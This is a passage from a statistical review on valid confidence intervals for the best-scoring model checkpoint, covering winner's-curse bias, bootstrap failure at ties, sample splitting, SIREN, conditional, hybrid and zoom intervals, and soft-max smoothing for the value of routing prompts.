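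Kasy's remedy is to require that the error of the function's linear approximation be small relative to the linear part, uniformly over the true means under consideration and not only at each one separately. A smooth function on a closed and bounded set of means meets this condition if its slopes are never all zero at once. But the theorem applies to a function that stays the same as n grows, so it does not by itself justify soft-max smoothing with a β that increases with n.

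Some statisticians call uniformly valid intervals "honest". In *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization*, Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2025) define honesty for confidence sets meant to contain the best option itself, which need not be unique. They warn that normal-theory and resampling methods can lose uniform validity when the limiting distribution changes abruptly with the true parameter values, as it does here at a tie.

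### What no estimator can achieve

A better estimator of the highest mean cannot fully solve the problem. *Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals* (Hirano and Porter, 2012) proves that, near a tie, no estimator of the highest mean has either of two properties that standard estimators have in smooth problems. An estimator is *regular* if the large-sample distribution of its scaled error is the same for every c. It is *locally asymptotically unbiased* if that distribution has mean zero for every c.

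Hirano and Porter's 2009 working paper gives a short argument for the second property. Near a tie, the large-sample problem reduces to observing normal variables with unknown means. The expected value of any estimator is then a smooth function of those means, because a small shift in the means only slightly changes the probability of each possible observation. The maximum of the means has a kink, so the expected value cannot equal it everywhere, and every estimator is biased for some values of c. This includes estimators that use bias corrections, several steps or resampling.

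Reducing the bias is still possible, but it can greatly increase the variance. The working paper cites a theorem by Doss and Sethuraman that when no unbiased estimator exists, any sequence of estimators whose bias goes to zero everywhere has a variance that goes to infinity everywhere. A developer who keeps correcting the highest score to remove its bias would eventually replace a moderate bias with an arbitrarily large variance.

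The 2012 version also rules out estimators that exceed the target with exactly a chosen probability at every nearby gap. A confidence bound therefore cannot have exactly 95% coverage at all of these gaps. Its coverage can still be at least 95%, and Hirano and Porter suggest one-sided criteria of this kind as an alternative. With two checkpoints and independent errors, a lower bound 1.955 standard errors below the highest score covers the best mean in 95% of repetitions at a tie and in up to 97.5% when one checkpoint is far ahead. The bound is wider than necessary when one checkpoint is ahead because c is unknown. The next section discusses intervals of this type.

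The theorem is about the best mean, which is a fixed number. A developer can still estimate the chosen checkpoint's own mean without bias, at any gap, by averaging over fresh prompts. But when the wrong checkpoint is selected, that average underestimates the best mean in expectation. With two checkpoints, the average shortfall is largest when the gap is about one standard error of the selection scores, where it is 0.24 standard errors.

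### Why the bootstrap fails at a tie

The bootstrap estimates the sampling error of the highest score by simulation. The developer draws 500 prompts with replacement from the 500 already scored, records the highest checkpoint average, and repeats this many times. The spread of these averages around the original highest score is the estimate.

In the bootstrap simulation, however, the observed averages serve as the true means, so the observed gap serves as the true gap. The observed averages of two tied checkpoints differ by 1.1 standard errors on average, however large n is. The simulation therefore usually has one checkpoint ahead when the two are really tied. With independent errors, the bootstrap's estimate of the bias averages 0.23 standard errors, while the actual bias is 0.56.

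Fang and Santos show that this failure is general. When the underlying averages have normal errors in large samples, the ordinary bootstrap reproduces the correct distribution only if the function that turns those averages into the estimate is fully differentiable at the true means. A non-normal large-sample distribution for the estimate is therefore a sign that the ordinary bootstrap does not work.

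One repair is to draw smaller samples of m prompts from the original n, either with replacement (the m-out-of-n bootstrap) or without (subsampling). Averages over fewer prompts are noisier, so the observed gap between checkpoints is smaller relative to the noise. For tied checkpoints with n = 500, the typical observed gap is 1.1 standard errors when the simulation uses all 500 prompts, but 0.2 when it uses m = 20. If m grows with n, but more slowly, the simulation approaches the correct distribution as n grows, both when checkpoints are exactly tied and when the true gap between them stays fixed.

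The repair can make intervals much wider. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that an m-out-of-n method for treatment policies produces intervals as wide as m observations would give. With m = 100 and n = 500, they would be 2.2 times as wide as intervals based on all the data. Rescaling the simulated errors to the full sample size avoids this widening, but the result still depends on m. Berman and colleagues found no established rule for choosing it. In their simulations, m = n^0.45, which would be 16 out of 500 prompts, corrected too much near ties and could push estimates below the truth. When m is close to n, the method behaves like the ordinary bootstrap and fails in the same way.

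Another repair is to test for a tie before choosing a distribution. In one of Fang and Santos's examples, the developer uses the leader's normal distribution if the observed lead exceeds a threshold, and the distribution of the larger of two normal variables otherwise. The threshold shrinks more slowly than the standard error as the sample grows, so the test eventually classifies exact ties and fixed gaps correctly.

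Near-ties remain a problem for both repairs. An interval designed for an exact tie between two checkpoints extends 2.24 standard errors below the highest score but only 1.00 above it, because the higher of two tied scores tends to be inflated. If the true gap is three standard errors, there is almost no inflation, and this interval contains the best mean in only 83% of repetitions. A rule that treats checkpoints as tied unless the lead exceeds a threshold could easily miss such a gap. With 500 prompts, a threshold that Berman and colleagues use for a bootstrap correction would be about 3.5 standard errors. They note that methods of this kind, including their own interval, are pointwise but not uniformly valid.

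Nearly all these misses occur because the interval's upper end is too low. A lower bound is safer. Fang and Santos prove that, when the function is a maximum, one-sided tests based on their method keep their error rate under small changes in the means.

### Why late checkpoints are usually close

Near-ties are likely among the last checkpoints of a training run, because performance typically levels off late in training and developers often reduce the size of the parameter updates as well. Suppose true performance still rises by 0.1 points from one checkpoint to the next. With 500 prompts, this gain is less than a twentieth of a standard error. Making it two standard errors would take a million prompts.

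Neighbouring checkpoints share much of their sampling error, so they are easier to compare than this calculation suggests, but the problem remains. If each response is either right or wrong and two checkpoints differ on a share p of prompts, the gap between them is at most p, while the noise in their measured difference over n prompts is about √(p/n). As the checkpoints become more alike, the largest possible gap shrinks faster than the noise. With p = 1% and 500 prompts, the noise is 0.45 points, but the gap is 0.2 points if the later checkpoint is right on 60% of the prompts where they differ.

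Shortlisting has a similar effect, because a developer who discards the clearly inferior candidates keeps the ones that are hardest to separate.

Direct measurements of the true gaps between successive checkpoints would be better evidence than these calculations. The closest comparison comes from website experiments. Berman and colleagues fitted a simulation to results from Optimizely, a platform for such tests, in which 82% of the treatments had no effect. With 5,700 visitors divided among two to ten treatments, the gap between the two best averaged about two standard errors, and many experiments had an exact tie for best. Checkpoints from one run may well be even closer, since each starts from the previous one's parameters.

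## Intervals that keep the argmax

A developer can keep choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy score and still report a valid interval, no matter how close the top scores are, by calculating the interval differently. Most methods for doing this give an interval for the chosen checkpoint's mean score. With proxy scores alone, that is the mean proxy score m_J. An interval for the checkpoint's true performance θ_J also requires true labels.

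The running example has 20 checkpoints and 500 prompts. The standard error is 2.24 points, so the ordinary interval extends 4.4 points on either side of the top score. Unless stated otherwise, interval widths for this example assume that errors are independent across checkpoints.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

Write C for the interval and J for the chosen checkpoint. Two guarantees are possible:

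marginal: P(m_J is in C) ≥ 0.95

conditional: P(m_k is in C, given J = k) ≥ 0.95 for every checkpoint k

Marginal coverage, also called unconditional coverage, is a weighted average of the conditional coverages. An interval with conditional coverage therefore also has marginal coverage. The reverse does not hold, because good coverage for checkpoints that win often can offset poor coverage for those that rarely win.

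Suppose a developer selects the higher-scoring of two checkpoints whose means are three standard errors apart, and uses an interval of 2.24 standard errors on either side of its score, which has valid marginal coverage. The developer selects the weaker checkpoint in 1.7% of repetitions, and the interval contains its mean in only 74% of those. If the means are five standard errors apart, the developer selects the weaker checkpoint in about one repetition in 5,000, and the interval contains its mean in 27% of those.

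*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical trial to illustrate the choice between conditional and marginal coverage. A claim about drug A, made because drug A won, needs conditional coverage, while a claim about whichever treatment wins may need only marginal coverage. Similarly, a developer who publishes a figure for one named checkpoint needs conditional coverage. A team that applies the same selection routine to every release, and wants 95% of its published intervals to contain the true value over the years, can accept marginal coverage.

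### Held-out prompts

The simplest method separates choosing from measuring:

1. Divide the 500 prompts at random into two halves of 250.
2. Keep the checkpoint with the highest average on one half.
3. Average that checkpoint's scores on the other half, and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors.

The choice of checkpoint doesn't depend on the measuring prompts, so the winner can be treated as fixed when its score is measured on them. The interval therefore has both conditional and marginal coverage for any number of checkpoints, any correlation between them and any selection rule. It needs only enough measuring prompts for the winner's average score to be roughly normal. With 250 prompts, the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval extends 6.2 points on either side of the estimate.

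Splitting the prompts in half makes the developer's choice worse. Suppose the checkpoints' real means follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.24 points. The winner on 500 prompts is expected to be 3.0 points better than the average checkpoint, while the winner on 250 prompts is expected to be only 2.4 points better. Using 400 prompts to choose and 100 to measure would improve the choice but widen the interval to 9.8 points on either side. The developer also cannot measure the winner of one half and then deploy the winner on all 500 prompts, because the guarantee covers only the checkpoint chosen on the first half.

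This trade-off matters when prompts are scarce. It almost disappears when the main limit is the number of responses, because only the winner has to answer the prompts used for measurement. Scoring 20 checkpoints on 500 prompts takes 10,000 responses. The same number is enough to compare all 20 on 475 prompts and then measure the winner on 500 fresh ones. The winner is then 2.9 points better than average instead of 3.0, and the interval is as narrow as the ordinary one.

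Splitting also discards information about the winner contained in the scores used to choose it. Andrews and colleagues construct intervals for the same target that use both halves and improve on the conventional split. Data carving, a related technique, picks the winner from scores with added noise, then computes the distribution of the winner's original score given that choice. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) compares it with other conditional methods.

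Cross-fitting swaps the roles of the two halves and averages the two results. It uses every prompt for measuring, but the halves may choose different checkpoints, in which case the average doesn't describe either one. In simulations by Berman and colleagues with two options and 20 to 100 observations, splitting had close to 95% coverage at exact ties, but coverage with cross-fitting could fall below that in the smaller samples.

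### SIREN: repeated splits of a frozen shortlist

Zhang and colleagues build on repeated splitting in a protocol they call SIREN, which they designed for prompts and programs found by automated search. It works as follows:

1. Finish the search, freeze the shortlist of candidates, and take a set of evaluation items that the search did not use.
2. Divide the items at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
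3. Average each candidate's scores on the scoring half, and turn the averages into soft-max weights.
4. Use those weights to average the candidates' held-out scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten random splits and average the results.
6. Calculate an interval with a multiplier bootstrap.

The multiplier bootstrap estimates how much the result would vary with a different set of items. An item affects the result directly when it is in a held-out half, and indirectly, through the weights, when it is in a scoring half. SIREN adds the two effects to get each item's contribution, using the slopes of the soft-max function to calculate the indirect effect. It then subtracts the average contribution from each item's contribution, multiplies each difference by a random normal number, and sums the products. The spread of 2,000 of these sums gives the interval. This doesn't require rerunning the search,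 and in one test it took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 for a bootstrap that resampled the items and repeated all the splits.

SIREN's target is the average result of this reporting rule for the frozen shortlist, with the splits held fixed. This is the performance of a soft-max mixture whose weights come from half the items. The guarantee applies to that mixture rather than to a single chosen checkpoint. It is also conditional on the completed search, so it does not cover the average performance of the whole search procedure. The theory requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, which excludes the argmax unless one candidate leads by a clear margin.

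In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items and two to ten candidates, the method's intervals covered their own target between 93.9% and 95.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the soft-max weights with the argmax in a test with two candidates and 500 items. Coverage was 93.6% at an exact tie, fell to 89.8% when the candidates differed by about four points of accuracy, and recovered at wider gaps. Soft-max coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% throughout. The argmax does worse because a small change in the scores usually leaves the winner unchanged, so its slope is zero and the bootstrap includes no variation from the choice, even though the winner often differs from split to split. As a result, the bootstrap underestimated the standard deviation by up to 15%.

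The experiments on MMLU-Pro covered 11 open-weight models, two subjects and two search methods. In each combination of subject and search method, the uncorrected top score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points too high, measured against a soft-max reference like SIREN's own target, while SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points. But when Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average absolute error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. The experiments therefore show that SIREN estimates its target accurately, but not that it would predict a deployed winner's performance better than the uncorrected top score does.

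In the running example, SIREN's default setting (β = 1) would give the 20 checkpoints almost equal weights. If they share half of their error variance, the interval would extend roughly 3.2 points on either side. This is narrower than the ordinary interval because averaging over 20 checkpoints cancels much of the error they don't share, which does not help a developer who deploys only one of them.

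### Simultaneous intervals

Another approach uses all 500 prompts for both purposes and makes the interval wide enough for any choice:

1. Calculate intervals for all 20 checkpoints, wide enough that they all contain their targets at once in at least 95% of repetitions.
2. Choose a checkpoint by any rule.
3. Report the interval that belongs to it.

Whenever all 20 intervals contain their true values, the reported one does too, so its marginal coverage is at least 95%. Andrews and colleagues call this a projection interval.

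The Bonferroni correction is the easiest way to carry out step 1. It divides the permitted 5% error equally among the checkpoints, so each gets 0.25%, or 0.125% at each end of its interval. The half-width rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02, or from 4.4 points to 6.8. It grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, reaching 3.48 standard errors for 100 and 4.06 for 1,000.

Bonferroni works for any correlation between the checkpoints, but a developer who estimates the correlations can get a narrower interval. The developer uses the estimated covariances to simulate the sampling errors of all 20 averages, then sets the half-width to the value that the largest absolute error exceeds in 5% of simulations. This half-width is 2.91 standard errors (6.5 points) if the checkpoints share half of their error variance, and 2.48 (5.5 points) if they share nine tenths. For checkpoints from one training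 run, the interval could be substantially narrower than Bonferroni's.

When all the checkpoints have the same standard error, this interval also covers the mean of the best checkpoint. If every observed average is within 3.02 standard errors of its mean, the highest average is within 3.02 standard errors of the highest mean. The guarantee also holds if the developer decides to deploy a different checkpoint, for example the second-ranked one because it is cheaper to run.

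The drawback is that the width does not depend on the data. In a tie among 20 independent checkpoints, actual coverage is 97.5%, because the highest of 20 scores almost never falls far below its mean. With a clear leader, coverage is 99.7%, and the interval is wider than necessary because it corrects for a selection problem that hardly exists.

### The conditional interval

The conditional interval of Andrews and colleagues adjusts to how close the top scores were. Their model has two vectors, X and Y, each with one entry per checkpoint. The selected checkpoint, J, is the one with the largest entry in X, and the target is the mean of Y_J. All the entries are jointly normal, with covariances that the developer estimates from the data. If the developer both selects and reports by proxy score, then Y = X. A developer who selects by proxy score but wants to know about true labels puts the average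 proxy scores in X and the average true labels in Y.

The case Y = X, with independent errors, shows the idea. Suppose checkpoint 1 wins with a score of x_1 and the runner-up scores x_2. Had checkpoint 1 scored below x_2, it would not have won, and nobody would be calculating an interval for it. Among repetitions in which checkpoint 1 wins and the runner-up scores x_2, the winning score therefore follows the usual normal curve around m_1, but with everything below x_2 cut off and the rest scaled up to a total probability of one. This is a truncated normal distribution:

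P(X_1 ≤ x) = [Φ((x − m_1)/σ) − Φ((x_2 − m_1)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((x_2 − m_1)/σ)], for x ≥ x_2

The interval follows in three steps:

1. Take a trial value for m_1.
2. Put the observed score x_1 into the formula to find the probability of a score no higher than that.
3. Keep the trial value if the probability is between 0.025 and 0.975, and repeat for other values.

The probability falls steadily as m_1 rises, so the values of m_1 that are kept form a single interval. Whatever the runner-up's score, this interval contains the true m_1 in exactly 95% of the repetitions in which checkpoint 1 wins, so it has conditional coverage.

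The table shows how far the interval extends in the running example, depending on the winner's lead. It also includes the hybrid interval, which combines the conditional and simultaneous approaches. All figures are in points.

| Lead over the runner-up | Conditional: below the score | Conditional: above | Hybrid: below the score | Hybrid: above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
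| 1 | 18.7 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The conditional interval is nearly the same as the ordinary one when the lead is seven points. If the lead shrinks to 0.2 points, which is a single prompt out of 500 when responses are either right or wrong, the interval extends 92 points downwards on a 100-point scale.

The interval's length comes from the shape of the normal curve's tail. Suppose the winner's real mean lies d standard errors below its score, where d is large, and the lead is g standard errors. Above the runner-up's score, the curve falls off almost exponentially, so the chance that a winning score exceeds the runner-up's by g or more is roughly exp(−d × g). The interval excludes the supposed mean only when this chance is below 0.025, which requires d to be at least about 3.7/g. Halving the lead therefore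 doubles the distance from the score to the interval's lower end. A poor checkpoint rarely wins, and when it does, it usually wins narrowly, so a narrow win is evidence of a low mean but hardly limits how low the mean could be.

Narrow wins are common among late checkpoints. If all 20 are equally good, the average lead is about one point, and about one repetition in six has a lead below 0.2 points. The interval's length is inversely proportional to the lead g, and leads near zero are common enough to make the average length infinite. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a general proof of this by Kivaranovic and Leeb.

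Shared errors make the problem less severe. If the checkpoints share a fraction r of their error variance, the cut-off is lead/(1 − r) below the winning score instead of one lead below it. With r = 0.5, a one-point lead gives the interval that the table lists for a two-point lead. But leads tend to be smaller when errors are shared, which offsets part of the gain.

### Selecting by proxy score and reporting true labels

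The two-vector model becomes more useful when X and Y differ. Suppose experts have rated the winner's responses to the same prompts that decided the selection. Let ρ again be the correlation between the sampling errors of one checkpoint's average proxy score and its average true label. Split the winner's average proxy score into a part proportional to its average label and a remainder that is independent of the label:

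X_J = remainder + ρ × (σ_proxy/σ_true) × Y_J

Now hold the remainder and the rivals' scores fixed. A lower value of Y_J would mean a lower proxy score, and below some point checkpoint J would have lost to the runner-up. That point is the cut-off for the true label:

cut-off = Y_J − (σ_true/σ_proxy) × (lead in proxy score)/ρ

The rest of the calculation is the same as before, with the average label in place of the average score. If ρ = 1, the cut-off is as close as when the developer selects by the labels. If ρ = 0, the cut-off is infinitely far away, so the ordinary interval is correct.

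With a lead of two points in proxy score, ρ = 0.6 and equal standard errors, the cut-off is 3.3 points below the average label, and the interval extends 6.4 points below it instead of 9.7.

The experts need to rate only the winner. Andrews and colleagues show that labels for the other checkpoints do not help construct the conditional interval. The developer must estimate how the winner's labels vary with every checkpoint's proxy scores, but the winner's labelled prompts are enough to do this. The interval for true performance remains valid even if the reward model is wrong about the winner, because the proxy scores enter only through the selection. The method is most useful when the labels already exist, since labels on fresh prompts would make the correction unnecessary.

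### The hybrid interval

Andrews and colleagues limit the length of the conditional interval by combining it with a simultaneous one:

1. Calculate a simultaneous interval with a very small error rate, by default 0.5%. For 20 checkpoints it extends 3.66 standard errors, or 8.2 points, on either side of the top score.
2. Recalculate the truncated normal distribution on the assumption that this interval contains the target. For each trial mean, the winning score must then lie within 3.66 standard errors of that mean, as well as above the runner-up's score.
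3. Keep the trial means for which the observed score is not in the extreme 2.26% at either end.

The value in step 3 is slightly below 2.5% to allow for the 0.5% of repetitions in which the assumption is false. The interval always lies inside the wide simultaneous one, so it cannot extend more than 8.2 points below the top score. This limit makes the interval slightly wider when one checkpoint clearly leads, extending it 2.00 standard errors instead of 1.96. Marginal coverage is between 95% and 95.5%.

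The hybrid interval no longer has the conditional guarantee. When a much weaker checkpoint wins by luck, its true mean is usually outside the simultaneous interval from step 1, and the hybrid interval then misses it too. Andrews and colleagues show that coverage in these cases approaches zero as the weaker checkpoint falls further behind.

They apply these intervals to a fund-raising experiment by Karlan and List, in which a charity wrote to 50,083 people using a control letter and 36 variants. The best variant raised $1.52 per letter, with a standard error of $0.35, and the runner-up raised $1.51. For the best variant's mean, the ordinary 95% interval is $0.83 to $2.20, the simultaneous interval is $0.40 to $2.63, the conditional interval is −$47.66 to $1.42, and the hybrid interval is $0.19 to $1.47. The hybrid interval is slightly shorter than the ordinary one, but it lies entirely below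 the observed average because winning by one cent is weak evidence of a high mean.

Andrews and colleagues also simulated the experiment 10,000 times, treating the observed averages as the true means. The ordinary interval had 92% coverage and a median length of $1.88. The simultaneous interval had almost 100% coverage and a length of $3.08. The conditional and hybrid intervals both had 97% coverage, but the median length was $5.91 for the conditional interval and $2.56 for the hybrid. The ordinary interval's coverage varied widely depending on which variant won. In the simulations that one variant won, the interval covered that variant's mean only 65% of the time.

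The conditional and hybrid intervals both work when checkpoints are nearly tied, where the ordinary bootstrap and the pre-tests fail. Andrews and colleagues prove that the intervals are uniformly valid over a large class of data distributions, even when the scores are only approximately normal and the developer estimates the covariances. The developer therefore does not need to know whether the leading checkpoints are tied.

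### The zoom correction

Zrnic and Fithian start from simultaneous intervals and try to avoid paying for checkpoints that had no real chance of winning. Their zoom correction tests possible values of the winner's mean one at a time:

1. Take a trial value t for the winner's mean.
2. Assign means to the other checkpoints that are as close to t as the data allow. A checkpoint with a score below t gets a mean one third of the way from its score to t, and any other checkpoint gets t itself.
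3. Calculate the half-width that a simultaneous interval would need if those were the real means. Checkpoints far below the best get generous intervals of their own, so they use up little of the 5% error, and the close rivals share the rest.
4. Keep t if the winner's score is within that half-width of it.

Step 2 treats the checkpoints as being as closely matched as they could plausibly be, so the half-width is never too small. The interval has marginal coverage, and when the method treats all checkpoints alike, it also covers the mean of the best checkpoint. If every other checkpoint is far below the selected one, the interval becomes the ordinary interval, whereas the hybrid interval never quite does.

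A version that works for any correlation reduces to one equation for each end. Let D_k be the winner's lead over checkpoint k in standard errors, with D_k = 0 for the winner itself. Let S(v) be the chance that a normal error exceeds v standard errors in either direction. The distance r from the score to the lower end solves

0.05 = sum over all k of S(max(r, (D_k − r)/3))

and the upper end has D_k + r in place of D_k − r. A checkpoint counts in full towards the lower end unless its D_k exceeds 4r. With 20 checkpoints, it has to be more than 12.1 standard errors behind the winner, or 27 points in the running example, before the lower end moves at all. For the upper end the threshold is 13.5 points.

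These are large gaps for checkpoints from the same run. If 15 of the 20 are early checkpoints that trail by 30 points, the interval shrinks from 6.8 to 5.8 points on either side. If all 20 are late checkpoints within a few points of each other, the zoom correction is identical to Bonferroni. Even then, a developer who knows the correlations can use them in step 3 to narrow the interval, as with simultaneous intervals.

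Zrnic and Fithian compared the widths of 90% intervals in simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. The zoom and hybrid intervals were generally similar, but the hybrid became wider when there were many candidates. Conditional intervals were often very wide, and their width varied greatly between data sets. On climate data, the zoom interval was about as wide as the hybrid for the warmest day, the coldest day and the coldest location, but somewhat wider for the warmest location. The conditional interval was very wide for the extreme days but the narrowest of all for the extreme locations, where the winner presumably had a clearer lead.

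They also applied zoom to image classifiers tested on ImageNet and to language models in Chatbot Arena. They had no usable estimate of the dependence between models, so they compared zoom only with other simultaneous methods. Zoom gave the narrowest intervals in all four comparisons. The same calculation produces a set of models that might each be the true best, and zoom reduced this set from nine models to six for Chatbot Arena win rates. These leaderboards include many models far behind the leader, which is the situation where zoom can improve most on the other methods.

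In a simulation by Bakshi and colleagues with normal data, the zoom interval failed to reach conditional coverage. Conditional intervals reached it but were 496% longer than those from their own method, which partly randomises the choice of winner. Zrnic and Fithian consider the hybrid interval typically the most powerful option when the data are close to normal and the developer can estimate the covariances. They suggest improving it by using the zoom correction for its initial simultaneous interval.

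### Bootstrap and empirical-likelihood intervals

Some methods approximate the distribution of the highest score instead of making the interval valid for every possible winner. These include the modified bootstraps, which resample fewer prompts or test for a tie first. Berman and colleagues tested versions that correct the bias and then bootstrap the whole correction to get an interval. This approach took the most computation of any they tried, and its coverage was worse than that of their own empirical likelihood interval.

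Empirical likelihood measures how unevenly the observations must be weighted to match each trial value of the best mean. The interval contains the values that require only mild reweighting. A preliminary test for a tie sets the threshold for how much reweighting to allow. In the modified bootstraps, a wrong test result can lead to simulating from the wrong distribution. Here it changes only the threshold, though the method is still only pointwise valid.

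In the simulations of Berman and colleagues, the empirical-likelihood interval had close to 95% coverage throughout. They recommend sample splitting for exact ties and the ordinary interval when one option is far ahead. For moderate gaps, they prefer the hybrid interval when the target is the chosen option and empirical likelihood when the target is the best option. With right-or-wrong outcomes and small samples, coverage fell below 95% for splitting and the hybrid interval, but not for empirical likelihood. Those samples had at most 100 observations, so the shortfall may matter less with 500 prompts.

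This table compares the main methods in the running example when the winner leads by one point and all 20 checkpoints are within 13 points of each other. "Mean" is the mean proxy score, unless the developer has true labels.

| Method | Target | Guarantee | Extent around the estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, 250 and 250 | Mean of the checkpoint chosen on one half | Conditional and marginal | 6.2 points on either side | Fewer prompts for choosing |
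| SIREN, β = 1 | Mean of a soft-max mixture of the frozen shortlist | Large-sample coverage, given the shortlist and splits | About 3.2 points on either side, if half the error variance is shared | Describes no single checkpoint |
| Simultaneous (Bonferroni) | Mean of the chosen checkpoint, and of the best | Marginal | 6.8 points on either side | Just as wide when one checkpoint clearly leads |
| Conditional | Mean of the chosen checkpoint | Conditional and marginal | 18.7 points below, 4.0 above | Extremely long in a close race |
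| Hybrid | Mean of the chosen checkpoint | Marginal | 8.1 points below, 4.1 above | Poor coverage when a weak checkpoint wins by luck |
| Zoom, any correlation | Mean of the chosen checkpoint, and of the best | Marginal | 6.8 points on either side | Improves on Bonferroni only if some rivals are far behind |

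## Estimating the best achievable value by soft-max smoothing

The intervals described so far mostly concern one checkpoint that answers every prompt. A developer could instead send each prompt to the checkpoint that handles it best, and might want to know how well the best possible assignment would perform. Whitehouse and colleagues use soft-max smoothing to construct a confidence interval for that performance. Their paper is about choosing treatments for patients, but the same mathematics applies to choosing checkpoints for prompts. The 2026 version incorporates earlier work by Chen and colleagues on patients who receive two treatments in succession.

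### The value of choosing separately for each prompt

Let Q(k, x) be the expected true label of checkpoint k on prompt x. The target is

V* = E[max_k Q(k, X)]

where the average runs over the whole prompt distribution. This takes the highest expected label for each prompt and then averages. The true performance of the best checkpoint reverses the order, averaging each checkpoint's labels first and then taking the highest average. V* is therefore at least as high.

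Suppose half of the prompts ask for code and half for prose. For checkpoints A, B and C from the three-checkpoint example, the table splits true performance by prompt type.

| | Code | Prose | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Checkpoint C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best choice for each prompt | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

A is the best single checkpoint, but sending code to A and prose to B would raise performance from 0.62 to 0.68. Whitehouse and colleagues call this difference the value of personalization. A developer can use it to judge whether a system for routing prompts is worth building. V* is an upper limit, because reaching it requires knowing Q exactly, and in practice Q varies from prompt to prompt, not just between two categories.

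The method needs only one labelled response per prompt. One checkpoint answers each of n prompts, and an expert provides the label Y. The probability that checkpoint k answers prompt x is p(k|x), which must be at least some positive minimum for every checkpoint and prompt. A developer who assigns checkpoints at random knows these probabilities, whereas a researcher with medical records has to estimate them. If Y were a proxy score, the same procedure would estimate the highest achievable mean proxy score instead.

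### Why tied prompts cause trouble

The maximum has a kink at any prompt where the top two checkpoints have the same expected label. Because V* is an average over all prompts, these ties matter only if they make up a positive share of prompts. For two treatments, *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment* (Luedtke and van der Laan, 2016) shows that V* fails to be a smooth function of the data distribution exactly when a positive share of cases has both a tie and some randomness in the outcome. Ties therefore cause problems when both checkpoints succeed on a prompt equally often but not always, and are harmless when both always succeed.

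Suppose a developer estimates Q on half of the data, sends each prompt in the other half to the checkpoint that looks best, and estimates how well this rule does. On tied prompts, luck determines which checkpoint looks best, and the choice keeps changing from sample to sample however large n is. The resulting interval is valid, but splitting the data in half makes it about √2 times as long as it could be. Cross-fitting would use all the data, but Luedtke and van der Laan point out that the two estimates then depend on each other in a complicated way, and the usual standard error is wrong.

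### The smoothed estimator

Whitehouse and colleagues replace the maximum at each prompt with a soft-max average. The weights w_k(x) are the usual soft-max weights with Q(k, x) in place of the observed averages, so they differ from prompt to prompt. The soft-max average is

S(x) = w_1(x) × Q(1, x) + … + w_K(x) × Q(K, x)

The average of S(X) over all prompts is the smoothed value V_β. It has no kinks, so standard methods can estimate it.

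Simply inserting an estimate of Q into S(x) would pass the errors in that estimate on to the result. A correction removes most of their effect. Let g_k(x) be the slope of the soft-max average with respect to Q(k, x), which is the amount by which S(x) changes per unit change in Q(k, x):

g_k(x) = w_k(x) × [1 + β × (Q(k, x) − S(x))]

If checkpoint k answered prompt x and earned the label Y, the prompt contributes

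S(x) + [g_k(x) / p(k|x)] × (Y − Q(k, x))

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the prompts at random into a few groups, for example five.
2. For each group, estimate Q (and p, if it is unknown) from the other groups.
3. Calculate the contribution of every prompt, using the estimates that did not involve it.
4. Average the n contributions, and add and subtract 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √n.

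An example with a single code prompt shows how the correction works. It leaves out checkpoint C, sets β = 20, and assumes that A and B are equally likely to answer. The estimates of Q are 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B, which gives S(x) = 0.696 and slopes of 1.05 for A and −0.05 for B. If the estimate for B is right but A's expected label is 0.74, the true soft-max average is 0.738, so the uncorrected value is 4.2 points too low.

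A's labels exceed the estimate by 0.04 on average. A answers only half the time, but dividing by p doubles the correction when it does, so the correction averages 1.05 × 0.04 = 0.042. The expected contribution is then 0.7385, within 0.05 points of the truth.

Statisticians call an estimator with this property Neyman orthogonal, meaning that small errors in the estimate of Q have no first-order effect on it. The remaining error is at most proportional to β × (error in Q)². The factor β appears because the soft-max average curves more sharply as β increases.

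### How far the soft-max average falls below the maximum

The corrected estimator targets V_β, but the developer wants V*. Write Δ_k(x) for the gap between the highest expected label on prompt x and that of checkpoint k. The soft-max average falls below the maximum by the weighted average of the gaps, and each weight w_k is at most exp(−β × Δ_k):

max_k Q(k, x) − S(x) ≤ sum over k of Δ_k(x) × exp(−β × Δ_k(x))

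Each term is zero at an exact tie, peaks at 0.37/β when the gap is 1/β, then quickly falls towards zero. The shortfall therefore comes mainly from prompts with small but nonzero gaps. *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for estimated decision rules, which often choose the wrong option near a tie, though each mistake loses little value.

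The total depends on how many prompts are nearly tied. Whitehouse and colleagues assume that, for small positive t, the density of the gaps at t is at most a constant times t^(δ−1). So the share of prompts with a gap between zero and t shrinks at least as fast as t^δ as t approaches zero. This share excludes exact ties, which can make up any proportion of the prompts.

The exponent δ describes how rare near-ties are. With δ = 1, halving t halves the share of prompts with gaps below t, so small gaps are spread about evenly near zero. With δ = 1/2, halving t lowers that share by only 29%, because gaps cluster near zero. With δ = 2, it lowers the share by three quarters. Luedtke and van der Laan, who use almost the same condition, find δ = 1 believable but are less sure about higher values when the data also contain exact ties and the cases' characteristics vary continuously.

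About β^−δ of the prompts have a gap below 1/β, and smoothing costs each of them at most about 1/β. Multiplying the two gives the bound

V* − V_β ≤ C × β^−(1+δ)

for some constant C and all large enough β. Without the condition on the gaps, the bias could be as large as order 1/β.

### Soft-max and softplus at exact ties

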